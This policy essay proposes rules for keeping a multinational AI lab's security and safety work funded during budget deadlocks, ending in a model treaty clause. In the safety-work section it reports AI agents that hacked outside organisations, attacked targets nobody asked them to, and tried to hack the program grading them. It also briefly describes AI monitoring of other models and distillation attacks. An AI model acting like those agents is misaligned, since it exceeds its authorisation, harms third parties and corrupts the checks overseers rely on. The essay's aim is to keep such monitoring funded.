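Rivals can also copy a model more slowly by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology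 company. A lab can stop distillation during a deadlock by closing its models to outside users. It would lose licensing income, but closing access takes almost no spending, so the lab would not need a guaranteed budget for this threat.

If the lab has stopped work, it could protect old models that nobody needs from theft with far fewer guards by encrypting the weights and storing them on disconnected disks in a vault. This would not work for a model that ministries or hospitals use every day, nor would it protect the lab's training methods, which its staff know and thieves also want. Moving everything into a vault also takes skilled people several weeks. The default rule could pay for full security at the start and require the director to move unused models into storage if the deadlock continues.

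The sceptic has a better point about what "security" might cover. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, which make the models harder for hackers to steal. In a joint lab, such a cluster would be both a security measure and a place to train a larger model. The protected budget should therefore cover guards, their supervisors, network monitoring, repairs and software fixes, and leave new computing clusters to a vote.

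Last year's staffing may still be too low. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and moved extra staff to the work. If AI tools keep finding flaws at this rate, a lab in deadlock could need many more engineers for a few months than its last budget paid for. The director should be able to borrow them from other teams without asking the board.

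### Safety work

The argument for protecting safety work is strongest where the lab's models are running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked outside organisations, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face (Young, 2026, *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described the Hugging Face case as a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Both companies had their usual staff at the time, so a lab that sent its monitoring team home but left its agents running would take a bigger risk.

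Monitoring also uses chips. A common method is to have one AI model read what another is doing and raise an alarm, so the computing needed grows with the amount of work the monitored model does.

A member could reply that the lab should switch the models off. That is a fair answer for models that only the lab's own researchers use, and it would save both running and monitoring costs. The default rule can let the lab run a model only while it pays to monitor it. If money ran short, the lab would then keep running and monitoring the models that outside users depend on, and switch off the rest.

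Testing a finished model that nobody uses yet is less urgent. Anthropic has delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, and a joint lab could also hold back a model until its members agreed a budget. However, the lab should at least finish the tests for dangerous abilities, because it would need to know roughly what a stored model can do to decide how closely to guard it. A model that could help somebody build a biological weapon needs more protection than one without dangerous abilities.

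Longer-term safety research is the hardest part to justify on grounds of urgency, because a three-month delay to a study of how models deceive people would rarely cause immediate harm. The better reason to protect it is that a freeze on training gives it time to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for companies to slow down so that safety research can do this. If a lab froze its safety research along with its training, the members would end the deadlock with the same safety questions unanswered, and some of the people who might have answered them would have left.

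Some members would not see this research as neutral. A government that wants the lab never to build a more powerful model could reasonably regard safety research as preparation for building one. But the same research also shows whether the existing models are safe to keep, which should matter to that government as much as to anyone.

### Compute

A lab must pay most of its compute bills whether or not it uses the chips. Suppose it pays €40 million a month to lease chips and €6 million for electricity, €4 million of which depends on how heavily it uses the chips. If it switches the chips off for six months, it saves €24 million out of €276 million, or less than 9%. The chips' owner could also take them back if the lease payments stopped, and the lab might wait a long time for replacements.

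There is a good case for paying existing contracts automatically. The main argument against it is that a director who expects a deadlock could sign a large five-year lease in November, leaving the members no choice but to pay for it in January. The rule could prevent this by covering only small renewals and contracts that the members approved in an earlier budget.

Idle chips lose value mostly because newer ones overtake them, and this happens to busy chips too. The loss is therefore a weaker argument for automatic funding than it seems, since funding would not prevent most of it. Automatic funding would pay for using the chips during the deadlock, but the members would still have to agree on which uses are worth paying for. Without starting a new training run, the lab could give the computing time to its safety team, rent it to universities or return it to the states that lent the machines.

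#### New training runs

Any default for new training runs favors some members over others. If funding continues, the lab trains its next model even though some members have refused to pay for it, and if funding stops, the members who want no new model get their way without winning a vote.

Those who want work to continue can point to competition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks a six-week delay is substantial for an American company, because its American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind it and Chinese models rarely more than six to 12 months. A deadlock as long as North Carolina's would use up that lead. Amodei also rejects a full stop, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. EFAI has no lead to protect, so for it the same argument would be about how far it falls behind.

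Those who want a freeze can reply that the lab can start a training run later, but cannot take back a model that someone has stolen or that has already done damage. This is persuasive about the model itself, but a lost lead may also be permanent. The balance depends on who else is building. Under MAGIC, a freeze would lose the lab little ground because it would have no legal rivals. A joint lab competing with several companies would lose more each month.

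Amodei's proposals are closer to a freeze than the argument about rivals suggests. In the same essay, in November 2026, he called for laws that would let governments control the pace of the most advanced AI. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. A company that can choose such a delay could also survive one imposed by the budget. A joint lab probably could too, provided everybody knew when the freeze would end.

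A run already under way is easier to deal with because training software regularly saves the state of the model, so the lab can stop the run and restart it later, losing a few hours' work. If the members approved the full cost of the run in an earlier budget, the lab should be able to finish it, as CERN's rule allows for approved construction. If they approved only the first stage, the lab should stop the run at the end of that stage.

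#### Research by AI systems

A freeze on new runs does not stop research on the chips the lab already has. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that AI agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside the company in 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

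Older organisations could assume that last year's budget would buy about last year's amount of work. A lab whose researchers are increasingly AI systems could speed up without hiring anyone or buying chips. Members who want to freeze capability research therefore have to write down what the chips may be used for, since limiting money or headcount would not achieve a freeze.

### Researchers and construction

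Researchers who work on making models more capable are hard to replace, so there is a good case for paying them through a deadlock. But if they are paid and have access to chips, they will go on doing research, and a member that blocked the budget to stop that research will have failed.

During its training delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. A joint lab could reassign its training teams in the same way during a freeze, which would help keep them at the lab and doing useful work. This is only a partial answer, because some specialists have skills that do not transfer well, and a few would leave anyway because they joined to build new models. The lab should also be able to fill vacancies in protected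 teams while leaving those in other teams open.

Construction needs less protection. If the lab has signed a contract for a new datacentre, it should pay what it owes, because the builder would otherwise claim penalties. New contracts can wait, except those for work that keeps the existing halls cool, powered and locked. A new hall mostly benefits the members who want the lab to grow.

### Two members who block the budget

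The choice of default rule affects members differently depending on what they want. Suppose the lab spent €120 million last year, with €40 million going to security and safety work and €80 million to training and everything else. Norland blocks the new budget because it thinks the next training run is unsafe. In another year, Sudland blocks the budget because safety tests keep delaying releases and Sudland wants a much smaller safety team.

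| Default rule | What Norland gets | What Sudland gets |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stops | No training, but also no guards or tests | No safety team, but no new models either |
| Everything continues at last year's level | Nothing, since training goes on | Nothing at first, then a slow squeeze as prices rise |
| Lower-of-two limit for each chapter | Less training if the draft cuts it | A smaller safety team if the draft cuts it |
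| Security, safety and existing contracts continue, new training stops | What it wanted, for as long as it keeps blocking | The safety team stays and new models stop |

Stopping all funding works badly for both Norland and Sudland. Norland would end the training but leave the existing models unguarded, which it would presumably consider worse. Sudland would lose the models it wanted sooner, so it would have reason to settle. But the other members would also be desperate for a deal, and might give up half the safety team to get one.

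If everything continues at last year's level, neither Norland nor Sudland gains much by blocking the budget. This protects the safety team from Sudland, but it also means Norland can't use the budget to stop a training run it considers reckless, even though it may be right about the danger. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the lab's founding text gives members another way to challenge a run on safety grounds. Without one, blocking the budget may be Norland's only way to protest.

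The lower-of-two limit rewards whoever influences the draft budget. If Sudland can persuade the director to propose €10 million less for the safety team, the cut takes effect on the first day of the deadlock. A lab that copied the EU's formula without changes would have this weakness, and only a complete stop in funding would be worse for safety work.

The last rule gives Sudland a strong reason to agree, because every month of deadlock holds up the models it wants while the safety team keeps working. But it also gives Norland exactly what it asked for, so Norland could block every budget for ten years and lose nothing. Norland would in effect have a veto over training, which the founding text may have deliberately denied it. Under the Forethought draft treaty, for example, most decisions need only a simple majority.

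One solution is to decide whether a run is safe separately from the budget. The freeze on new runs would apply at the start of a deadlock, and any member could ask an independent safety panel to judge the disputed run. If the panel found the run too dangerous, it would stay frozen whatever happened to the budget. If the panel found it acceptable, the lab could go ahead with a run no larger than its largest so far. Norland would then have to persuade experts that the run was dangerous, which is fairer than letting it block the run by withholding its vote. The panel's members would need fixed terms that did not depend on the budget, or Norland and Sudland would fight over who sat on it.

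The members also could not know each other's motives. A government whose own companies compete with the lab can call a training run unsafe when it only wants to delay it. Sudland would probably cite efficiency and not admit that it wanted to underfund the safety team. A default rule that depended on a member's reasons would favour whichever member presented its reasons best, so the rule should produce a tolerable result whatever the reasons are.

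### Telling safety work from capability work

If the lab funds safety work and freezes everything else, its researchers have a strong reason to call their projects safety work, and some of them would be right. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, the method that made chatbots helpful, began partly as research on how to make AI follow human wishes. Mathur reports that Anthropic is trying to make its models better aligned by improving their training data and the simulated tasks they practise on. An outsider could easily take this work for ordinary capability research, and it might well improve both alignment and capabilities.

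The opposite trick is possible too. A director who sides with Sudland could classify a safety project as capability research and freeze it.

Anthropic's rules show how hard it is to police the boundary between safety work and other work. In November 2026 it promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt, and that it has not promised to log which jobs used the new model or to publish the log. The blogger is openly hostile to Anthropic, but the objection does not depend on that. A joint lab's protected budget would have the same weakness.

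#### Who should certify the work

The director knows the projects best and can decide in a day, but is responsible for the lab's results and would be judging their own staff's work. The board has the authority, but it has already failed to agree on a budget, and each project would give its members another thing to disagree about.

An outside auditor is more independent. Some members of EuroHPC, the EU's joint body for supercomputers, contribute services or equipment. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569*, an independent external auditor certifies what these contributions cost, and EuroHPC can check the method if it has doubts. An auditor could likewise confirm that a project used 200,000 chip-hours, but could not tell whether the project made the model safer or only more capable.

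That judgment needs people who understand AI research and can see the work itself. METR and other evaluators now work inside some AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but observes that companies have given less access than they first promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. thezvi also doubts written risk reports, because a determined company could get round the requirement. Amodei admits that his company chooses what its reports include and omit. A joint lab's founders should therefore write the evaluators' access into the founding text before any dispute arises, and pay them from the protected budget, since a member could otherwise weaken the checks by blocking their fees.

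The timing of the labels matters as much as the choice of certifier. If the lab labels each project when the members first approve it, nobody knows yet whether a deadlock is coming or which label will bring more funding. Those labels would stay fixed during a deadlock. Only new or changed projects would need a new label, which the evaluators could assign within a week or two. Some researchers would label everything safety work as a precaution, so the evaluators should check a random sample every year.

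#### How misuse would show

Records of chip use would reveal the crudest cheating, which is training a large model on the safety budget. That training needs thousands of chips working together for weeks, while safety tests mostly consist of many small jobs. A lab with 10,000 chips has about 7.3 million chip-hours a month, of which its safety teams would take about 1.1 million if they normally use 15%. If their use jumped to 3.5 million in the first month of a deadlock, someone should ask why. The cause might be innocent, such as an urgent search for a flaw, but if a single job had held 4,000 chips for four weeks, it would account for 2.7 million of those hours and look more like training.

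The lab could also keep a register of every model it saves above a certain size, and test its best model on the same tasks at the start of the deadlock and every month after. If the scores rose quickly while capability research was supposed to be frozen, some of the protected work had been mislabelled. These checks would miss small improvements to training methods, which need few chips and may exist only in a researcher's notebook until the next training run.

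A further rule would greatly reduce what researchers could gain by labelling a capability project as safety work. The lab could use anything it produced with protected money during the deadlock in its monitoring and security systems at once, but not in its next general model until the members agreed a budget. Real safety improvements would sometimes reach that model a few months late, but this seems acceptable because the freeze would delay the model anyway.

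### How public AI bodies keep their funding today

Governments have not written default rules this specific for the AI bodies they already fund. Most of these bodies depend on the rules of a larger institution. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models sold in Europe, is part of the European Commission, so provisional twelfths would cover it along with the rest of the Commission. The American testing centre lost its funding in October 2025, when the Commerce Department did.

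The British government set up its AI Security Institute inside its science and technology department. Each spring Parliament normally votes departments an advance, usually about 45% of the current year's money, to last until it approves the full budget in the summer. The advance is temporary and needs a vote, like an American continuing resolution, but it is much more dependable because a British government nearly always has a majority in the House of Commons and would normally fall if it could not get its spending approved. The governments that own a joint lab would have no such majority.

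EuroHPC is the closest existing body to a joint AI lab, since the EU, participating states and private members own and fund it together. Its founding regulation, as adopted in 2021, keeps it in existence until the end of 2033. The EU contributes up to €3.08 billion, but only if the participating states at least match it. This gives the states a good reason to pay, although a state that withheld its money could endanger the EU's share too. The EU's money comes from three programmes in the 2021–2027 budget framework, and the regulation allows new calls for projects only until the end of 2027, or 2028 in justified cases. EuroHPC will therefore continue to exist after the framework ends, but whether it can start anything new depends on the negotiations over the next one.

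Bodies of this type follow a model set of financial rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/887* (2019). EuroHPC's own rules are probably similar. Under Article 7 of the model, staff can commit the year's money from 1 January, but only once the board has definitively adopted the budget. Article 7 also repeats the October clause of the EU's Financial Regulation, which lets staff commit money early for routine administrative costs. Rent, cleaning and guarding contracts would probably qualify, but a new lease on research computers probably would not.

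The *Financial Rules of the Smart Network and Services Joint Undertaking* (2022), which govern an EU research body for mobile networks, repeat these articles. They also require the board to adopt each year's budget by the end of the previous year, but set no consequence for missing that deadline. A body with these rules can carry unused money forward for up to three years, but only by entering it in a new budget. During a deadlock, it could therefore have money in the bank that it cannot spend.

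One clause in both texts would suit a deadlocked lab if it were changed. The director may move up to 10% of a budget line from one main part of the budget to another. Larger transfers take effect unless the board objects within three weeks. A deadlocked board could not agree to object, so the director would decide. The director could then move more money to guards, but could also empty the safety budget. A lab could apply the three-week rule to transfers into protected work and require a board vote for transfers out of it.

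The EU is also preparing much larger facilities. In December 2025 the European Parliament voted by 604 to 37, with 18 abstentions, for a proposal to extend EuroHPC to AI gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)*. Under a Council of the EU text, EuroHPC and the member states would buy computing time at these sites through joint procurement agreements. These contracts give some protection because the buyers owe the money once they have signed, but they protect the site's owner more than the researchers. If a government could not sign the next contract because it had no budget, its researchers would lose their computing time even though the machines kept running.

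### The case for letting everything stop

The opposite position is that a joint AI lab should have no automatic funding. Its supporters can argue that when a school or a river commission works for a few months without a proper budget, the worst result is usually some wasted money, whereas a lab that builds the most capable AI systems could do serious harm. The governments' willingness to pay is the clearest sign that they still want the lab to take that risk. They can withhold money without technical knowledge, and without relying on a safety panel that could overrule them or be misled into approving the wrong project. On this view, governments that can no longer agree to pay for the lab have withdrawn their permission for it, and the work should stop until they give it again.

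This position also avoids arguments about how to label costs. Each protected cost tends to justify another, since guards need a building, monitored models need chips, and chips need engineers. After a few deadlocks the protected list might cover most of the lab, leaving the members unable to stop it. The OSCE ran on an old budget for four years, and a lab could train several generations of models in that time.

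A lab that knew its money could stop would also have to sign shorter leases, rehearse a shutdown, avoid making hospitals or ministries depend on its models, and keep its weights ready to move into a vault. These are good habits for any lab that handles dangerous systems.

This case is convincing for new training runs, new buildings and larger clusters, and it is compatible with freezing them. It is less convincing for guards and monitoring, because closing a lab safely takes work. Staff have to switch off the models, find and encrypt every copy of the weights, and keep watch over the vault. Even the American Antideficiency Act lets staff stay long enough to close an office in an orderly way, and the vault needs guarding long after the office has closed.

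A consistent supporter could answer that the lab should delete the weights if the members have not agreed by a certain date, leaving nothing to guard. But any member that can block the budget could then destroy what all of them had paid for, and would be tempted to threaten this in a dispute. Some members might also quietly copy the weights as the date approached, and those copies would probably be less well protected than the originals.

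Stopping everything may not make the lab smaller. In the earlier example of two governments, the cautious one would accept twice the budget it wanted if the alternative was closure. A member that favours a complete stop to restrain the lab would therefore weaken its own position in every negotiation before the deadline.

The researchers would not wait for the governments to agree either, and those who left for private AI companies would take their knowledge of the lab's methods with them.

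## Setting the amount, the time limit and the source of cash: a worked example

The lab in this section is invented. It spent €12 billion last year, about the yearly cost of the European lab that Petropoulos and colleagues proposed, and its director has drafted a budget of €18 billion for the new year. The draft raises every line except safety work, which it cuts by a fifth. By 1 January, the members have not agreed on a budget.

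In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the cost of renting a gigawatt of AI computing at $10–13 billion a year. The lab's €7.2 billion for compute would therefore rent between half and four fifths of a gigawatt. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The invented lab would be a serious one, but well behind the largest companies.

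### Three monthly limits

Rule A allows one twelfth of last year's amount for each budget line. Rule B applies the EU's lower-of-two limit to each line. Rule C gives security and safety work a twelfth of the higher figure, compute and research staff a twelfth of last year's amount, and new construction nothing.

| € billion | Last year | Draft | Rule A, per month | Rule B, per month | Rule C, per month |
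|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 7.2 | 10.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Construction | 2.4 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Research staff | 1.2 | 1.62 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Security | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Safety work | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.825 |

A government that looked only at the totals would see almost no difference between Rules A and B. The missing €10 million a month all comes out of safety work. Over a year that is €120 million, or the cost of 400 people if each costs the lab €300,000 a year.

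Whether this happens depends on the wording. The Unified Patent Court's statute, in the text from the European Patent Office, limits each heading to one-twelfth of last year's amount, but also requires that the money made available not exceed "one-twelfth of those provided for in the draft budget". If the second limit applies to the draft as a whole, the invented lab's limit is the lower of €1.0 billion and €1.5 billion, and safety work keeps its €50 million. If it applies to each heading, safety work loses a fifth of that. The EU's text is clear on this. *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2018/1046* (2018), the predecessor of the current Financial Regulation, already compared each chapter with "the same chapter of the draft budget".

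The director could repair the damage under Rule B by moving money. The current Financial Regulation, published on EUR-Lex, lets the Commission move up to 10% of some operational lines to other chapters under the same title without asking permission. A tenth of the lab's compute line is €720 million a year, six times what safety work has lost. But the director wrote the draft that made the cut and is unlikely to undo it.

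Rule C avoids this problem, but because the higher figure counts, the director can enlarge a protected line by putting a large figure in the draft. A draft of €3 billion for security would release €250 million a month without a vote. A ceiling of one and a half times last year's amount would prevent this and still allow the €0.9 billion in the example.

Rule C also assumes that last year's building work is finished and paid for. If the lab still owed builders €600 million this year, the rule would have to allow another €50 million a month to pay them.

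The protection can also disappear when the members agree a budget. Suppose they adopt the director's draft on 1 July and, as in the EU, earlier spending counts against it. By then the lab has spent €300 million on safety work under Rule C, so only €180 million of the new €480 million is left. That is €30 million a month for the second half of the year, 40% less than in the first half. For the protected lines, the new amounts should apply only to the remaining months.

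### A large bill in February

AI companies pay for a lot of computing long before they use it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the big technology companies' spending goes on datacentre leases and power contracts for future capacity. The invented lab also buys a year's electricity in advance, for €1.8 billion due by the end of February. Its other compute bills, mostly chip leases, come to €450 million a month.

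By the end of February the lab therefore owes €2.7 billion for compute, but Rule B has allowed it €1.2 billion, which leaves a gap of €1.5 billion. The EU's rule permits only whole extra twelfths, so the members would have to authorise three, of €600 million each.

Paying early would not increase the lab's spending over the year. After February it would have €4.5 billion of last year's €7.2 billion left, exactly enough for its bills over the remaining ten months. It would only need permission to pay early, but with the EU's 30-day wait the members would have to vote by 29 January, and a government whose vote they needed could ask for something in return.

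The OSCE's flat rule is more generous, but it would still leave the lab €0.9 billion short in February. It releases a quarter of the old budget on 1 January, which here would be €1.8 billion for compute.

It is better to let the director pay bills without a vote when they fall due, if they come from approved contracts or small renewals and the budget line stays within last year's total.

Under the EU's formula for commitments, the lab could commit a quarter of last year's amount on 1 January, which for this line is exactly €1.8 billion. It could lawfully sign the electricity contract that day but then be forbidden to pay the bill.

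### Nine months, then half

An old budget can stay in force for years, as the OSCE's did, so a rule needs a point at which the spending limits change. Rule C halves the limits for compute and research staff after nine months. From October the lab may spend €300 million a month on compute and €50 million on research staff, while the limits for security and safety work stay the same. The total monthly limit drops from €825 million to €475 million, and the year's total comes to €8.85 billion, 26% below last year.

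This is far harsher than the American versions. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a think tank, lists a bill by Representative Lloyd Smucker that would have cut funding by 5% at once and by 2% more every 60 days. Over a full year that averages about 10%, or €1.2 billion for the invented lab. Congress enacted a milder version in 2023. According to Good Authority, a political science site, it set a 1% across-the-board cut for the end of April 2024 if any temporary funding was still in place on 1 January. For the lab, that would be €120 million.

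Safety and security work gets priority on the remaining chips. If safety teams normally use 15% of the lab's chip-hours, they keep that amount after the halving, and it becomes 30% of the smaller total. The other teams drop from 85% of the original total to 35%, a cut of nearly 60% in their computing.

#### What the rest of the world does in nine months

In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. That is growth of roughly 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

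The growth rate of the total stock matters more for the lab's position. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of all AI chips sold to date had grown 2.6 times in a year. Capacity for running AI agents grew faster, at 4.6 times, because newer chips have more and faster memory, which agents need. If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and the lab keeps the same chips, its share after *t* years is 1/*g*^*t* of what it was.

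| Time since 1 January | Lab's share of total compute, compared with the start | Lab's share of capacity for running agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 68% |
| 6 months | 62% | 47% |
| 9 months | 49% | 32% |
| 12 months, chips unchanged | 38% | 22% |
| 12 months, half the chips | 19% | 11% |

The second column is the less certain of the two. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives Epoch AI's 90% range for annual growth in total AI chip computing power as 4.2 to 5.1 times. It also reports that in a check with one real model, a leading chip reached only about half of its calculated throughput. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow.

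Even so, by the time the halving arrives, the lab will already have lost half its share by standing still. Halving its chips then reduces its share by as much as another nine months of standing still would. A member that wants the lab to keep up with the leading companies will feel strong pressure long before October. The halving adds little to that pressure and favours any member that wants a smaller lab.

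A frozen budget buys more each year if the lab can spend it on new chips. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, or 45% before adjusting for inflation. If rents follow purchase prices, a lab that could swap all its chips after a year would have 45% more computing for the same money, though its share would fall to 56% of its old level. Most labs could not swap them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, which keep the same chips in use for several years.

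#### Where the halving fails

Long leases also make the halving hard to carry out. With its electricity paid, the lab still owes €450 million a month for compute in October, but Rule C now allows it only €300 million, so it would have to break a third of its contracts. The founders could require every long lease to let the lab return half the chips after nine months of deadlock, but the chips' owner would charge for that option. Or they could halve the chip-hours that ordinary research may use and let the lab rent the idle chips to outside users. This would limit how much research goes on, which is what members argue about, without breaking any contracts.

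Halving the research staff looks like a mistake. It saves €50 million a month, or €150 million by the end of the year, which is little more than 1% of last year's budget. The lab loses half of its researchers, and the best of them will have read the rule in January and left by the summer. Freezing research hiring and moving the current researchers to protected work costs more but keeps them.

There is a reasonable case for having no step-down. CRFB's *Congress Could End Government Shutdown Drama Once and For All* argues that US states with automatic funding pass their budgets on time just as often as other states. If so, the lab would not need a threat to get an agreement. Andersen and colleagues did find a delay of two to three weeks, but that is short compared with nine months. A stronger argument for a step-down is that governments that have not approved a budget for most of a year should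 not still be paying for research at full speed. A limit on chip-hours would respect that with fairly little disruption.

### When a member stops paying

Suppose the largest member owes 30% of the budget and pays nothing. Under Rule C the lab may spend €825 million a month, so it is short €247.5 million a month. A reserve of €1.5 billion would cover that gap for just over six months (1.5/0.2475), until early July.

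After that the lab receives about €578 million a month. It spends €125 million of this on security and safety work and €100 million on research staff, which leaves about €353 million for compute bills of €450 million. The lab could keep its guards, testers and researchers, but would fall behind on about a fifth of its leases.

Because of the February electricity bill, a reserve that looks big enough for six months runs out in two. By the end of February the lab has to pay €2.7 billion for compute and €450 million for everything else, €3.15 billion in all. If every member pays in monthly instalments, the lab has received only €1.65 billion by then, and covering the €1.5 billion gap empties the reserve. If the largest member pays nothing, the lab is still almost €500 million short after spending all its cash.

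The lab would need €2.66 billion in reserve, plus cover for the electricity, to survive a full year without the 30% and with the halving in October.

### Reserves, escrow, prepaid contributions and borrowing

A reserve is money the lab holds itself. Escrow is money that a third party, usually a bank, holds and releases when a stated condition is met. Prepaid contributions reach the lab early in the year, before a dispute can become entrenched. If the lab borrows, it can cover the gap now and repay the loan later from the overdue contributions.

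| Source | What it would take in the example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| General reserve | €2.66 billion for a year without the largest member | One large bill can empty it, and members may vote to spend it in a good year |
| Escrow for security and safety work only | €1.5 billion for a year, even if no member pays | A vague release condition lets one member dispute it |
| Prepaid contributions | Seven twelfths by 31 January, the rest by 15 July | A government with no budget of its own may be unable to pay |
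| Borrowing | About €3 billion over a year without the halving | Lenders pull back when the main payer has just defaulted |

In the escrow row, security and safety work together cost €125 million a month under Rule C, so the €1.5 billion that lasts six months as a general reserve would pay for both for a year with no contributions. Safety teams also need chips. If they use 15% of the compute line, that adds €90 million a month, and the escrow lasts seven months.

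The release condition should be a fact that a bank can check, such as a date passing without a signed budget. The lab also needs permission to spend the money once it arrives. EU law gives this permission automatically when the money is assigned revenue, which includes extra contributions that member states give for a stated purpose. Assigned revenue can also be carried over into later years. A lab could treat its escrow in the same way, so that each release automatically comes with permission to spend it.

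Prepaid contributions work best when the lab bases them on last year's full budget, as the EU's supplementary research programmes do when no budget exists. In the example, the members owe €7 billion by 31 January and €5 billion by 15 July. Without the largest member's payments, the lab receives €4.9 billion and then €3.5 billion, for a total of €8.4 billion. A year of Rule C without the halving costs €9.9 billion, so the lab needs a reserve of €1.5 billion to cover the difference.

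The members who pay may well complain that they are also paying for a construction programme that has stopped. Together they pay about €1.47 billion more than their share of the lab's spending. The lab should record the excess as an advance and repay it when the largest member settles its debt.

Borrowing is cheap in comparison. If the lab borrowed the missing €247.5 million at the start of each month at 5% interest, a year would cost about €80 million, which the rule could charge to the member in arrears. EU bodies may not raise loans within their budgets, but CERN can take short-term loans. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. This is weaker evidence for a joint lab, because Anthropic can show lenders and investors its customers, while a joint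 lab in its early years could show them only its members' promises, one of which would just have been broken. The lab would have to arrange a credit line before any dispute.

Three of these measures work better together than any one does alone: putting the €1.5 billion in escrow for security and safety work, collecting contributions early, and arranging a credit line. The lab then runs short only twice, by about €550 million at the end of January, before the first contributions arrive, and by about €475 million in mid-July. It borrows for a few weeks each time, at a cost of a few million euros, and ends December with no bank debt and no cash left over. Any surprise would break this plan, so a real lab should arrange a credit line perhaps twice as large.

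### A model clause

The clause below starts from Rule C and fixes what failed in the tests. Its figures suit the invented lab. The nine months, the half and the 50% ceiling are judgements that founders should replace with their own.

1. This article applies from the first day of any financial year for which the members have not adopted a budget. It needs no vote, and it ends when a budget takes effect.
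2. The reference budget is the last one the members adopted, with its later amendments, raised each year in line with an agreed price index. For the lab's first year, an annex sets the amounts. Any conditions the members attached to the reference budget still apply.
3. Each month the lab may spend on security and on safety work one twelfth of the reference amount or of the director's draft, whichever is higher. The draft may not raise either line by more than half. The director may move money into these lines but not out of them.
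4. Each month the lab may spend one twelfth of the reference amount on compute, and the same share on research staff. It may pay for construction it has already ordered but may not order more. It may start a new training run only if the independent safety panel has cleared it and the run is no larger than the largest the lab has completed.
5. Safety and security work has first call on the lab's chips, up to the share of chip-hours it used in the reference year. Members that lend machine time must go on lending the same hours.
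6. The director may pay a bill when it falls due, even if it exceeds the month's limit. The members must have approved the contract, or the contract must renew an approved one for no more than a year at the same volume. The line must stay within its reference amount for the year.
7. From the tenth month, other research may use only half as many chip-hours as before, and the lab rents the rest to outside users. From the same date, members' companies receive no new contracts and members may not use the lab's spare computing time.
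8. Members owe the contributions they owed under the reference budget, seven twelfths by 31 January and five twelfths by 15 July. Interest runs from those dates. If the lab has cash left at the end of the year, it repays the members who paid in full.
9. An escrow account holds a year's cost of security and safety work. The bank releases each month's share on the first day of the month while this article applies, and the lab may spend that money without further permission. The director may also borrow up to the amount of unpaid contributions.
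10. If cash runs short, the director pays in this order: security and the monitoring of running models, with the power and chips they need; other safety work; salaries; existing contracts; everything else.
11. A budget that the members adopt during the year changes the limits for security and safety work only for the months that remain.
12. Two thirds of the members may change the figures in this article. While it applies, they may only raise the limits for security and safety work.

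The last sentence of paragraph 2 addresses a point that the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP) makes about automatic funding in the United States. CBPP observes that congressional committees attach detailed instructions to broad budget accounts, and that these instructions would no longer bind the administration under an automatic rule. Likewise, if the conditions on the lab's budget lapsed, its director would have more control over last year's money than the members ever gave.

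Paragraph 7 is the most likely to cause trouble in a negotiation. A country that expects to win many contracts will want it removed. Without it, the members who want a smaller lab would lose nothing by waiting.

### Checklist for judging a clause

Each of these questions takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet and the lab's real budget.

- Does the wording still produce a figure in the lab's first year, and in the second year of a deadlock?
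- If the draft gives safety work nothing, what does the clause give it? Under Rule B the answer is nothing.
- Which bills fall due in the first 90 days, and does the limit cover them on the day?
- If the largest member pays nothing, in which month does the cash run out? Run this test again with the biggest bill of the year included.
- Who has to agree before the lab can spend more, and could that be the government that blocked the budget?
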